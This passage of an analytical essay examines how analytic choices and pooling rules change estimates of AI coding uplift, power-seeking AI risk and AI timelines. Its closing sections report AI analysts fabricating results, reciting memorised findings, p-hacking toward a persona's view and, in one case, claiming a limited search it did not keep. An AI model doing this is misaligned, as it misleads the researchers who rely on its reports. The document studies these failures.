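For tasks that never went through a final review, Becker and colleagues filled in the missing review time with the average for the same condition, and they reported that other ways of filling it in gave similar results. Leaving out the first 25 tasks, which had used a different method of randomisation, made no important difference. They also examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence that six did not, and they could not settle the other ten. Several of the five are specific to experienced people working on large, familiar projects, so the slowdown may not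 apply to other programmers.

The trial estimated the effect of being allowed to use AI, because developers could ignore the tools. That estimate is useful to a manager deciding whether to provide AI. If developers had to use AI on every task, the speedup or slowdown might be larger. The outcome was the time developers reported spending, although the team checked screen recordings for a sample of the work.

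### Why METR changed the experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that the data were too unreliable to show how much AI now speeds people up. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

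The result was misreported almost immediately. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts claiming that new research had found an 18% productivity boost. The posts left out the new developers, who were most of the sample, and METR's warning about the data. The 18% figure was also miscalculated, since someone who needs 18% less time for each task gets about 22% more done in an hour.

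METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these figures. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people from taking part.

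An analyst can therefore get very different answers from the second experiment. Combining METR's two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a speed-up of about 6%, with an interval from 16% faster to 5% slower. TFD (2026) also got 6% from the raw data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and then looked for groups of tasks and people with larger effects.

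| Analysis of the second experiment | Reduction in time with AI |
|---|---|
| METR, new developers | 4% |
| METR, returning developers | 18% |
| TFD, everyone | 6% |
| TFD, tasks that developers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour | 12% |
| TFD, the developer with the largest estimated effect | 25% |
| TFD, rough allowance for missing tasks and people | 20% |

TFD is unusually open about how it reached the last three figures. It used the one-hour cut-off partly because this gave a large difference between groups of tasks, after a first attempt with another measure had given odd results. The 20% assumes that half of the possible tasks and developers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble the most favourable cases in the data, including the single developer with the largest effect. TFD says that this is not a best guess. The 20% is useful as an upper-end scenario, but it is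 not a corrected estimate of the speed-up because it depends on those assumptions.

Each of METR's options for its next experiment introduces a different problem. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or not at all would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but would probably put off even more of the people who rely on AI. Giving everyone the same set tasks would prevent developers from selecting tasks, but Becker and colleagues noted that earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, perhaps because such tasks suit AI unusually well. A future METR trial could therefore find a much larger speed-up partly because of its design.

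| Choice in METR's experiments | Direction |
|---|---|
| Experienced developers on projects they know well (first experiment) | Reassurance |
| Estimating the effect of permission to use AI | Towards no effect |
| Developers choose which tasks to submit (a serious problem in the second experiment) | Reassurance |
| Lower pay in the second experiment | Reassurance |
| METR's reading of the second estimates as probably too low | Alarm |

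### Who paid, and which data are open

| Trial | Funding | What outsiders can reanalyse |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | Analysis code is public, but the paper does not say whether participants' records are |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 study | OpenAI ran it on its own model, with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific | Raw data, according to OpenAI, but not the tasks and grading rules, which it withheld for security |
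| METR's developer experiments | METR, which lives mostly on donations | Data from both experiments |

The first trial cannot sensibly be classed as either a company's or a safety philanthropy's. It cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti, and its funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder that works on preventing biological catastrophes. Each had one representative on the trial's advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff at six AI companies also helped design or run the trial.

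OpenAI's study fits the suspicion that a company will play down the dangers of its own product, since the strict correction produced a milder headline result. But OpenAI also published the footnote on which Marcus based his attack, and it gave the experts a less restricted model, which should have made the uplift larger. METR's funding would suggest the opposite suspicion, that it will exaggerate the dangers, yet it published the slowdown result, the most reassuring one for anyone worried about rapid progress in AI. METR's later argument that the new estimates are too low is more alarming, but most of the evidence for it is what developers said about their own behaviour.

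## Risk models and forecasts under other assumptions

METR's time horizons and the uplift trials are based on records of what people or AI systems did, while a risk model is a list of assumptions, each assigned a number, that are combined into a probability or a date. An analyst can still run a kind of multiverse analysis on a risk model by replacing an assumption, a number or the rule for combining them and recalculating. No data limit how far the numbers can move, so the results can vary much more than they do in a trial.

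### Six premises multiplied together

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one worry about AI into six premises. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The worry is that by 2070 AI systems will take power from humans and so destroy humanity's long-term potential. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, which allowed him to multiply them:

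$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5% highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Modest increases in the first five probabilities, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, double the product to 10.4%.

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the report and give their own numbers, which are available through *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows how Carlsmith's total changes when one of his six numbers is replaced with the lowest or highest a reviewer gave. It leaves out two reviewers who did not give separate numbers for all the middle premises.

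| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Total with the lowest | Total with the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans strategically and outperforms people at powerful tasks becomes feasible | 65% | 10–90% | 0.8% | 7.1% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20–90% | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 0.1–80% | 0.01% | 10.3% |
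| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 10–95% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5–95% | 0.06% | 12.2% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 2.7% | 5.3% |

In a model like this, one low probability can reduce the total almost to zero, but a very high total requires high probabilities throughout. Even a reviewer who was certain that humanity would lose power, but agreed with Carlsmith about everything else, would reach only 12.8%.

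### Twelve reviewers as analysts

The reviewers resemble the teams in a many-analysts study, except that they received an argument instead of a dataset.

| Reviewer | Probability by 2070 | One of the reviewer's points |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Doubts that people would lose power permanently |
| Anonymous academic | Below 0.001% | Human misuse of AI might prompt society to correct problems |
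| Garfinkel | 0.4% | It may be easy to select for AI that doesn't seek power |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | People could correct failures fairly easily unless progress were sudden |
| Wallace | 2% | Building such AI may require understanding its goals |
| Anonymous engineer | 2% | Warning signs would prevent the worst failures |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | Somewhat more optimistic about avoiding damaging failures |
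| Nanda | 9% | The report neglects the biases of people deploying AI |
| Levinstein | 12% | The balance between safe and unsafe AI systems needs more attention |
| Lifland | 30% | The report underrates the danger of having many developers |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | Expects powerful AI by about 2030 and an inadequate response |
| Soares | Above 77% | Expects society to respond incompetently |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Seven reviewers' estimates were below Carlsmith's 5% and five were above it. Some of the spread comes from differences over what was being estimated. The anonymous academic may have misread the last premise, and Lifland would put the probability at 35–40% if it covered any existential catastrophe that AI causes.

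The reviewers were not fully independent. Open Philanthropy chose them, they read Carlsmith's reasoning before answering, and they were told that he would see their answers by default (the instructions are reproduced in Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*). If this drew any of them towards his 5% estimate, independent reviewers would have disagreed even more.

Some reviewers also rejected multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He and Soares worried about what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. When people break an event into many steps, they tend to give each step a middling probability and forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, so the product is too low.

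Adding steps can lower the estimate further. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* imagined adding absurd conditions, such as the universe not having collapsed. Ten conditions at 99% each would cut the estimate by about a tenth. Lifland thought the report should have asked what a safe future requires instead of what a catastrophe requires. Six things with a 60% probability each have about a 5% chance of all happening, so the risk is about 5% if a catastrophe requires all six and about 95% if safety does.

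With money from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment later asked similar questions of 21 superforecasters, who have strong records on shorter-term questions. Their median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. When the question was worded differently, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if human-level AI arrives by 2070. Carlsmith did not move his estimates far towards theirs, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him.

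### Pooling three estimates

If three reviewers put a risk at 0.1%, 5% and 40%, anyone who wants a single number from them has to choose a pooling rule.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.1 + 5 + 40) ÷ 3 | 15% |
| Median | The middle value | 5% |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.40 | 2.7% |

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the three reviewers has the correct model of the world and we have no idea which. The risk then has a one-in-three chance of being 40%, which alone contributes 13 percentage points to the mean. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should usually use this figure, because it gives the expected loss. But low estimates barely affect it. If the first reviewer had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would still be 15%.

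The median is useful when we suspect the extreme answers are careless or overconfident. If the highest estimate rose from 40% to 90%, the median would still be 5%. That is a weakness if the third reviewer knows something the others don't.

The geometric mean treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as being as large as the step from 1% to 10%. This suits cases where people disagree by factors of ten and each has some of the evidence. It is also very sensitive to the lowest estimate. Changing 0.1% to 0.001% cuts the result from 2.7% to 0.6%, and an estimate of zero makes the result zero.

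The geometric mean has another flaw when applied directly to probabilities. The geometric mean of the three chances of catastrophe is 2.7% and that of the three chances of no catastrophe is 83%, which don't add up to 100%. Forecasters therefore usually take the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and convert it back to a probability, which gives 3.2% here.

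The risk estimates from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers have an arithmetic mean of about 17%, a median of 2.8% and a geometric mean of 1%, counting "above 77%" as 77% and "below 0.001%" as 0.001%. Without Thorstad's estimate, the geometric mean would be 2.7%. The geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean whenever the reviewers' estimates differ, so an analyst who chooses it will report a lower risk.

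### Replacing single numbers with distributions

The Future Fund, a philanthropy, held a contest in 2022 for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe, given human-level AI, at about 15%, and said that an estimate below 7% or above 35% would be a major change. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates), put the risk from out-of-control AI at 1.6%.

Bates surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and a related blog about a version of Carlsmith's premises. This version assumed that human-level AI would be invented and added a step to separate accidents from deliberate misuse. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each multiplied six answers, taking one respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations.

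About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave at least 50%. The distribution is skewed because the answers are multiplied together, so a single low answer keeps the result low. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise it.

The essay and Bates's replies to comments contain enough figures to compare several analyses of the same answers.

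| Treatment of the 42 respondents' answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Pool each question first, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Mix answers between people, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Mix answers after dropping the top and bottom tenth, then take the geometric mean of the odds | About 7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
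| Mix answers between people, then take the geometric mean of the odds (published) | 1.6% |

The published figure is the lowest of the six. One commenter pointed out that the arithmetic mean of the same simulations, 9.65%, was within the fund's range, so the essay's claim of a major change depended on the pooling rule. Bates preferred the geometric mean only weakly and thought the shape of the distribution mattered more than any average.

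Mixing the answers assumes that someone who is optimistic about one step is no more likely to be optimistic about the next. Another commenter imagined two people, one who gives all six steps 10% and one who gives them all 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because most combinations include several of the first person's 10% answers. Bates agreed that this was the strongest argument against the method but found only modest correlations in the survey. Even so, mixing nearly halved the arithmetic mean in the table.

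A third commenter objected that a probability of a probability is just a probability, so someone who thinks a 3% risk and a 33% risk are equally likely should act as if the risk were 18%. Bates replied with the example of a house that might have faulty wiring. If houses wired by one electrician have a 50% chance of a fire each year and other houses have a 1% chance, the owner should first find out who did the wiring, but the owner can't see that from the average. This is a good reason to report the distribution, but it doesn't justify using 1.6% as the headline figure.

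### The growth curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a short story about rapid AI progress, came out in 2025 with models to support its dates. One model extrapolates the growth of time horizons to estimate when AI could match the best programmers. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the computational physicist who writes as titotal objected to the shape of the model's curve. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for factual errors before publication.

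According to *The practical value of flawed models*, which summarises the critique, the model gave about 40% probability to growth that reaches infinity within a few years whatever the starting point. Any curve on which each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last behaves this way. Suppose that the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less. The time needed for *n* doublings is

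$$4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)^2 + \dots = 40\,(1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months}$$

which never exceeds 40 months, even for infinitely many doublings. The table shows how long a system would take to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) from three starting points.

| Horizon today | Doublings needed | Steady 4-month doublings | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.4 | 30 months | 22 months |
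| 1 minute | 13.3 | 53 months | 30 months |
| 1 second | 19.2 | 77 months | 35 months |

Starting from one second instead of one hour delays the forecast date by 47 months under steady growth but by only 13 under accelerating growth. Growth could accelerate if AI systems speed up the research that improves them. But if a model assumes acceleration, measurements of today's systems have little influence on the forecast date. Moss fitted several different growth curves to METR's records about equally well, so past data can't easily show which assumption is right.

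The critique also found that the simulation never used a fitted curve that was a major part of the authors' second method, and that the graph they had shown the public did not match the curve in their code. These errors of reporting or programming are harder to defend than a debatable assumption. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the authors admitted a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the model was bad. They said they would soon release a new model. An updated version had already come out on 8 June 2025, shortly before the critique, and titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it.

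An outside commentary, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, attributed much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model should match past data, and argued that titotal was sometimes too strict. Another forecaster, who had read a draft of the critique, used METR's paper to reach a median date of 2030 and gave 2027 less than a 10% chance.

The date also depends on which time horizon counts as matching a top programmer. In the example above, raising the threshold from a working month to a working year (about 2,000 hours) delays the date by 14 months under steady growth and 6 months under accelerating growth. When forecasters revise a date, readers need to know how much of the change comes from new evidence and how much from a new threshold.

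### Pooling the AI Impacts survey again

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when AI will reach various milestones. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The original analysts fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and took the arithmetic mean of the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested both steps on the 2023 data.

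A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. Some fits were very poor. When one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that pass exactly through every point, the combined forecast hardly changed.

Changing the pooling rule had a large effect, and its direction depended on the date. At early dates, most researchers think full automation very unlikely and a few think it likely, so the median probability is below the mean. At late dates, most are nearly certain of it and a few still doubt it, so the median is above the mean. Compared with the mean, the median is therefore more reassuring about the next twenty years and more alarming about the end of the century.

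The survey also asked about the same event in two ways, as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and as machines being able to do every occupation. The forecast dates should logically be close, but they were decades apart. Adamczewski combined the answers to the two questions with equal weight and used the median.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
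|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both questions | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The new median date is 26 years later than the original date for tasks and 37 years earlier than the original date for occupations. It is therefore reassuring only in comparison with the tasks date, which is probably the one most readers had seen. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, of which six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. Seven articles is a small sample, and the tasks question may be easier to explain, but this is direct evidence of readers passing on the more alarming of two available results.

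The wording of the questions mattered as much as the statistics. Researchers who were asked when the chance of automating all tasks would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of 50%, which puts the same point about twice as far away. Changing the curve or pooling rule can't show which group's answers were closer to its real beliefs. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is a better pooling rule than the mean, and advises reporting a range of dates instead of a single year.

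### Reassuring changes to alarming models

Most of these reanalyses gave more reassuring results. The superforecasters, Bates and a majority of Carlsmith's reviewers gave lower risks than he did, and the critique of *AI 2027* weakened the case for an early date. Superforecasters' answers were also reassuring when used in Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates when the computing power for transformative AI will be affordable. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* put some of their forecasts into the model and got a 3% chance that this would happen by 2030. The main exceptions are Carlsmith's own revision, the five reviewers who gave higher risks than he did, and Adamczewski's earlier date for occupations.

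People chose these models for reanalysis partly because they were alarming. Few critics would bother to take apart a model that put the risk at one in a million. We should therefore expect new analysts to get lower numbers, as in the hundred-study project, and those lower numbers don't show that risk models lean towards alarm. The contest also gave entrants a reason to produce surprising numbers, although it would have rewarded a much higher estimate as well as a lower one.

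The results don't simply follow the funder's interests either. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, employed Carlsmith and paid for the superforecasters, whose estimate was a fifth of his original one. If it had wanted only alarming numbers, it would have had little reason to commission or publish those reviews. But all the reviewers worked from Carlsmith's six premises, so their estimates share any errors in them.

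## AI agents as the analysts

Carlsmith had a dozen reviewers, and Aczel and colleagues thought they could recruit at most 500 people to reanalyse a hundred studies. AI analysts, which are AI agents that receive data and a question and carry out the whole statistical analysis, remove this limit on the number of analysts. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that one run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that price, the 504 reanalyses for which Aczel and colleagues paid about $50,000 would have cost less than $850.

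Researchers can give the same AI analyst a different opinion, erase its memory and start again, and record every statistical model it tried and abandoned, none of which they can do with people. It is still uncertain whether a prompt biases an AI analyst in a similar way to how a grant biases a person.

### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets

Bertran and colleagues ran their AI analysts on four language models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from the Chinese Qwen family. The datasets were the red-card records, METR's first trial of programmers, and a long-running US election survey. The analysts used the survey to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely. Each analyst had up to an hour to clean the data, choose a model, write the code and decide whether the data supported the hypothesis.

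Each analyst also had one of five personas. One was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was convinced that it was true. The fourth was told to search for the most supportive analysis it could defend. The fifth got a stronger version of the same instructions, which included an order not to mention them in its report.

In the pilot, some analysts had invented their results, and others had reported the red-card findings they remembered from training instead of analysing the data. So a separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

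In the election survey, the most aggressive persona declared the hypothesis supported 34 percentage points more often than the sceptical one. The difference was 66 points for METR's trial, where the hypothesis was that AI slows programmers down, so the aggressive analysts favoured the reassuring conclusion. The difference between the sceptic and the believer, neither of which was told to search for supporting results, was modest.

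The auditor rejected more than half the runs of the two searching personas and just over a fifth of the other personas' runs. These rejections narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. The auditor also missed some simpler mistakes. In under 1% of runs, the analyst's verdict on the hypothesis contradicted the direction of its own estimate, and Bertran and colleagues corrected these verdicts with a fixed rule.

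In another test, the researchers gave the AI analysts the written method of one human red-card team and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around that team's original result. A detailed description of a method can therefore remove most of the freedom that the personas had exploited.

### Agents with opposed opinions

Miao and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the immigration data and one of two personas. One was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and believed the evidence showed that immigration undermines support for welfare. The other wanted much looser laws and believed the opposite. Both had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither was told to search for a particular answer.

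Each agent worked in ten rounds, and in each round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. After the last round it chose one of its 100 models as its headline finding. Twenty agents per persona did this for the immigration question, and others did so for questions about coffee, social media and gut bacteria, for a total of 160 reports.

The pro-immigration agents estimated that a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population would leave public support for welfare 2.0 percentage points higher than the anti-immigration agents estimated. Miao and colleagues compare this with a 2.8-point gap between human teams and conclude that the agents reproduced 72% of it.

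That comparison is weaker than it sounds, and not only because the human result is disputed. Miao and colleagues labelled a team anti-immigration if it had expressed a strong belief that immigration reduces support for welfare. Borjas and Breznau had sorted teams by their opinions about immigration law, which were almost uncorrelated with that belief. As a result, Borjas and Breznau had 134 models from anti-immigration teams and 575 from pro-immigration teams, while Miao and colleagues had 516 and 381. Their AI personas also combined the opinion and the belief, which the human researchers usually did not. The 72% therefore doesn't measure how well AI agents imitate politically biased people.

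A test on scrambled data gives better evidence that the personas mattered. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so any remaining link with attitudes to welfare was due to chance. The two personas still reported results 0.8 points apart.

The records show that the two personas got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them widened from round to round, and again when each agent chose its headline model. For example, two agents with opposite personas both found a small negative link in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and decided to adjust for them. Either response would look reasonable in a published paper.

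The personas also favoured different measures of immigration. Statistical models that used the foreign-born share of the population mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the yearly flow of migrants tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows as the anti-immigration agents.

### What passing a review means

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, reviewed the 160 reports and passed 137 (86%). Miao and colleagues chose it so that no model would judge its own work. It saw a summary of each analysis and judged whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Another AI agent had already checked the code behind each headline result and repaired faulty margins of error, so 86% isn't the pass rate of the agents' unaided work.

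Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, three to each analysis, without knowing that an AI had produced them. A majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The AI reviewer's verdict matched the majority's in 28 cases, or 70%. But if one reviewer passes 86% of analyses and another passes 78%, and neither has any idea what the other is doing, they will agree about

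$$0.86 \times 0.78 + 0.14 \times 0.22 \approx 70\%$$

of the time. The AI reviewer may have passed a slightly different share of these 40, but there is little sign that it could tell which analyses the statisticians would reject. The statisticians agreed only weakly with one another too.

The human reviewers passed most of the analyses, including ones from both sides of each question. A reader who checks one report for errors is therefore unlikely to notice that its author leaned toward one side. This conclusion doesn't depend on the AI reviewer.

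### Estimates that hardly moved

A month earlier, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had done a similar experiment on the same immigration data and got a different result. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, they ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt, then again with a prompt that began by describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favours tougher laws. For both agents, the average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, a negligible change and away from the persona's belief. The number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. Twenty runs are too few to distinguish these changes from chance.

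They also tried an explicit instruction to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, neutral prompt | Claude Code, told to select | Codex, neutral prompt | Codex, told to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were negative and significant | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

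Claude Code's conclusions reversed while its estimates changed little. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated beforehand what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. With the instruction to select, only eight did. But their own counts show that this can't be the main explanation, because stating a rule gave little protection once the agent was told to find a particular answer. With that instruction, 18 of the 20 runs declared support, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support.

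Recording only the agents' estimates would have missed nearly all of this. A comparison of company-funded and philanthropy-funded analysts could also miss a bias if both groups produced similar numbers but described them differently.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiment by Bertran and colleagues helps to explain the conflict, since it also gave agents opposed beliefs without telling them to search.

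| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a check on GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models |
| Opinions compared | Anti-immigration and pro-immigration | Anti-immigration and none | Hypothesis probably false and probably true |
| Use of the persona | Reminder before every round | Stated once | Stated once |
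| Way of working | 100 models in ten rounds, each guided by earlier results | Written plan before any analysis, then an order not to tune results | One run, with the estimand fixed |
| Main comparison | The one model each agent chose | Average of all models in a run | Share of runs that supported the hypothesis |
| Effect of opinion alone | Clear | None detectable | Modest |

The outcome measure and the comparison group could account for much of the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap between two opposed personas grows steadily from zero in the first round to 0.014 in the tenth, and that the agents' headline choices are 0.020 apart. The average gap over the ten rounds is 0.007. If the researchers replace one persona with a neutral analyst halfway between the two, the average gap falls to 0.0035, about a sixth of the gap between headline choices. Alizadeh and colleagues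 could easily have missed an effect of that size.

Newer models are a less convincing explanation. Stated beliefs had little effect on the more recent models that Alizadeh and colleagues used, and Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, report that personas seem to have little effect on the latest generation. But stated beliefs also had little effect on the models that Bertran and colleagues used, which were older than those of Miao and colleagues. Fixing the estimand doesn't explain the difference either, because Miao and colleagues found a similar gap when they fixed it.

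The long search is probably the most important difference. In the ten-round experiment, an agent saw its results nine times before the final round, and each time the prompt included a reminder to recall its perspective before choosing what to try next. Alizadeh and colleagues required a plan instead. If this explanation is right, a written plan would be an easy defence against an analyst's opinions, although their other experiment shows that it is a poor one against instructions. Running the ten-round procedure on the same model with and without the reminders would test the explanation.

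### The m-value

Miao and colleagues also used their agents to judge the work of human analysts, by calculating how extreme each reported result was among the plausible analyses. For a reported result *t*, their version of the m-value is

$$m = 2 \times \min(\text{share of analyses with results} \le t,\ \text{share with results} \ge t)$$

The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction. A P value measures how often chance would give a result as extreme in new data under the same analysis, whereas the m-value measures how extreme the result is among different analyses of the same data. In the invented uplift trial, two of the eight specifications gave an uplift of 3 points or less, so the share is 0.25 and the published result has an m-value of 0.5. The published result is the lowest estimate in its multiverse, which is unremarkable with so few specifications.

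To get a much larger set of analyses, Miao and colleagues propose what they call the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. An AI model reads the question and writes personas for the opposing sides, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data, and the researchers keep every model they fit as well as the ones they choose.
3. An AI reviewer removes analyses with serious errors.
4. The researchers sort what is left by result. This is a specification curve that agents have drawn up instead of a person.
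5. They find where the reported result falls and calculate its m-value.

For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 models for around $100, and 4,392 of the models passed review. About 71% of the estimates were negative. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the typical confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis mattered much more than sampling error.

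Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 models that 42 human teams had submitted. Of these models, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been random draws from the agents' collection. Among statistically significant models, 40% of the human teams' models had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

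It is also consistent with people and AI agents having different habits. About a fifth of the human models were of types that the agents never tried. In the other immigration experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues compared about 857,000 pairs of models from different groups (the human teams, Claude Code and Codex) and found none that matched on all 174 recorded choices. Neither of their agents included Poland, Hungary or four other Eastern European countries that some human teams had used. A human result can therefore be extreme compared with the agents' results because the agents all leave out the same options. The 897 models were also everything the teams submitted, about 21 per team, so many were never a team's headline finding.

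Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on who chooses the personas. Suppose agents analyse an uplift trial in 1,000 ways and 20 of these give an uplift of 3 points or less. A published result of 3 points has an m-value of 0.04, which looks suspicious. Someone adds 500 analyses from a persona convinced AI is harmless, and 100 of them give 3 points or less. The share rises to 120 in 1,500 and the m-value to 0.16, although neither the trial nor the published analysis has changed.

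This is less of a problem for a study of lean, which could measure both sides' papers against the same collection. Adding a persona would shift every paper's position without changing their order. But such a study should use the one-sided share, because the doubled version gives the same score to a very reassuring result and a very alarming one, and in the immigration data both groups of teams had too many extreme results.

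### Replaying the analyst

Gunsilius and colleagues asked whether an AI analyst's P values can be trusted. They gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Across four agents, the rate of statistically significant findings ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's rate was 88%. A single test chosen in advance would have given a significant result 5% of the time. An analyst who ran independent tests and reported the best one would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 41 to reach 88%. The prompt invited this behaviour, but a busy researcher might well write it.

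Their correction relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can do the same job again without remembering the first attempt.

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports an analysis with a P value, *u*.
2. The researchers draw many smaller random samples from the data and run the agent's finished code on each one. This costs almost nothing.
3. They separate the samples in which that code gives a P value of *u* or less from the others.
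4. They start the agent afresh, with the original prompt, on samples from each pile, and record how often it ends up choosing the same analysis.

If the agent chooses it in a share $a_1$ of the favourable samples and a share $a_0$ of the others, the corrected P value is

$$p = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

Suppose that an agent reports a P value of 0.02, and that it would choose the same analysis in 60% of the samples where that analysis gives a P value of 0.02 or less, and in 20% of the others. In 1,000 datasets with no real effect, about 20 would give a P value that low, and the agent would report the analysis in 12 of them. It would also report it in 196 of the other 980. Of these 208 reports, 12, or 5.8%, would have a P value of 0.02 or less. The corrected P value is therefore 0.058, which is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

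In one application, Gunsilius and colleagues used data from a well-known minimum wage study. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. In the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it limited its search is therefore poor evidence that it did.

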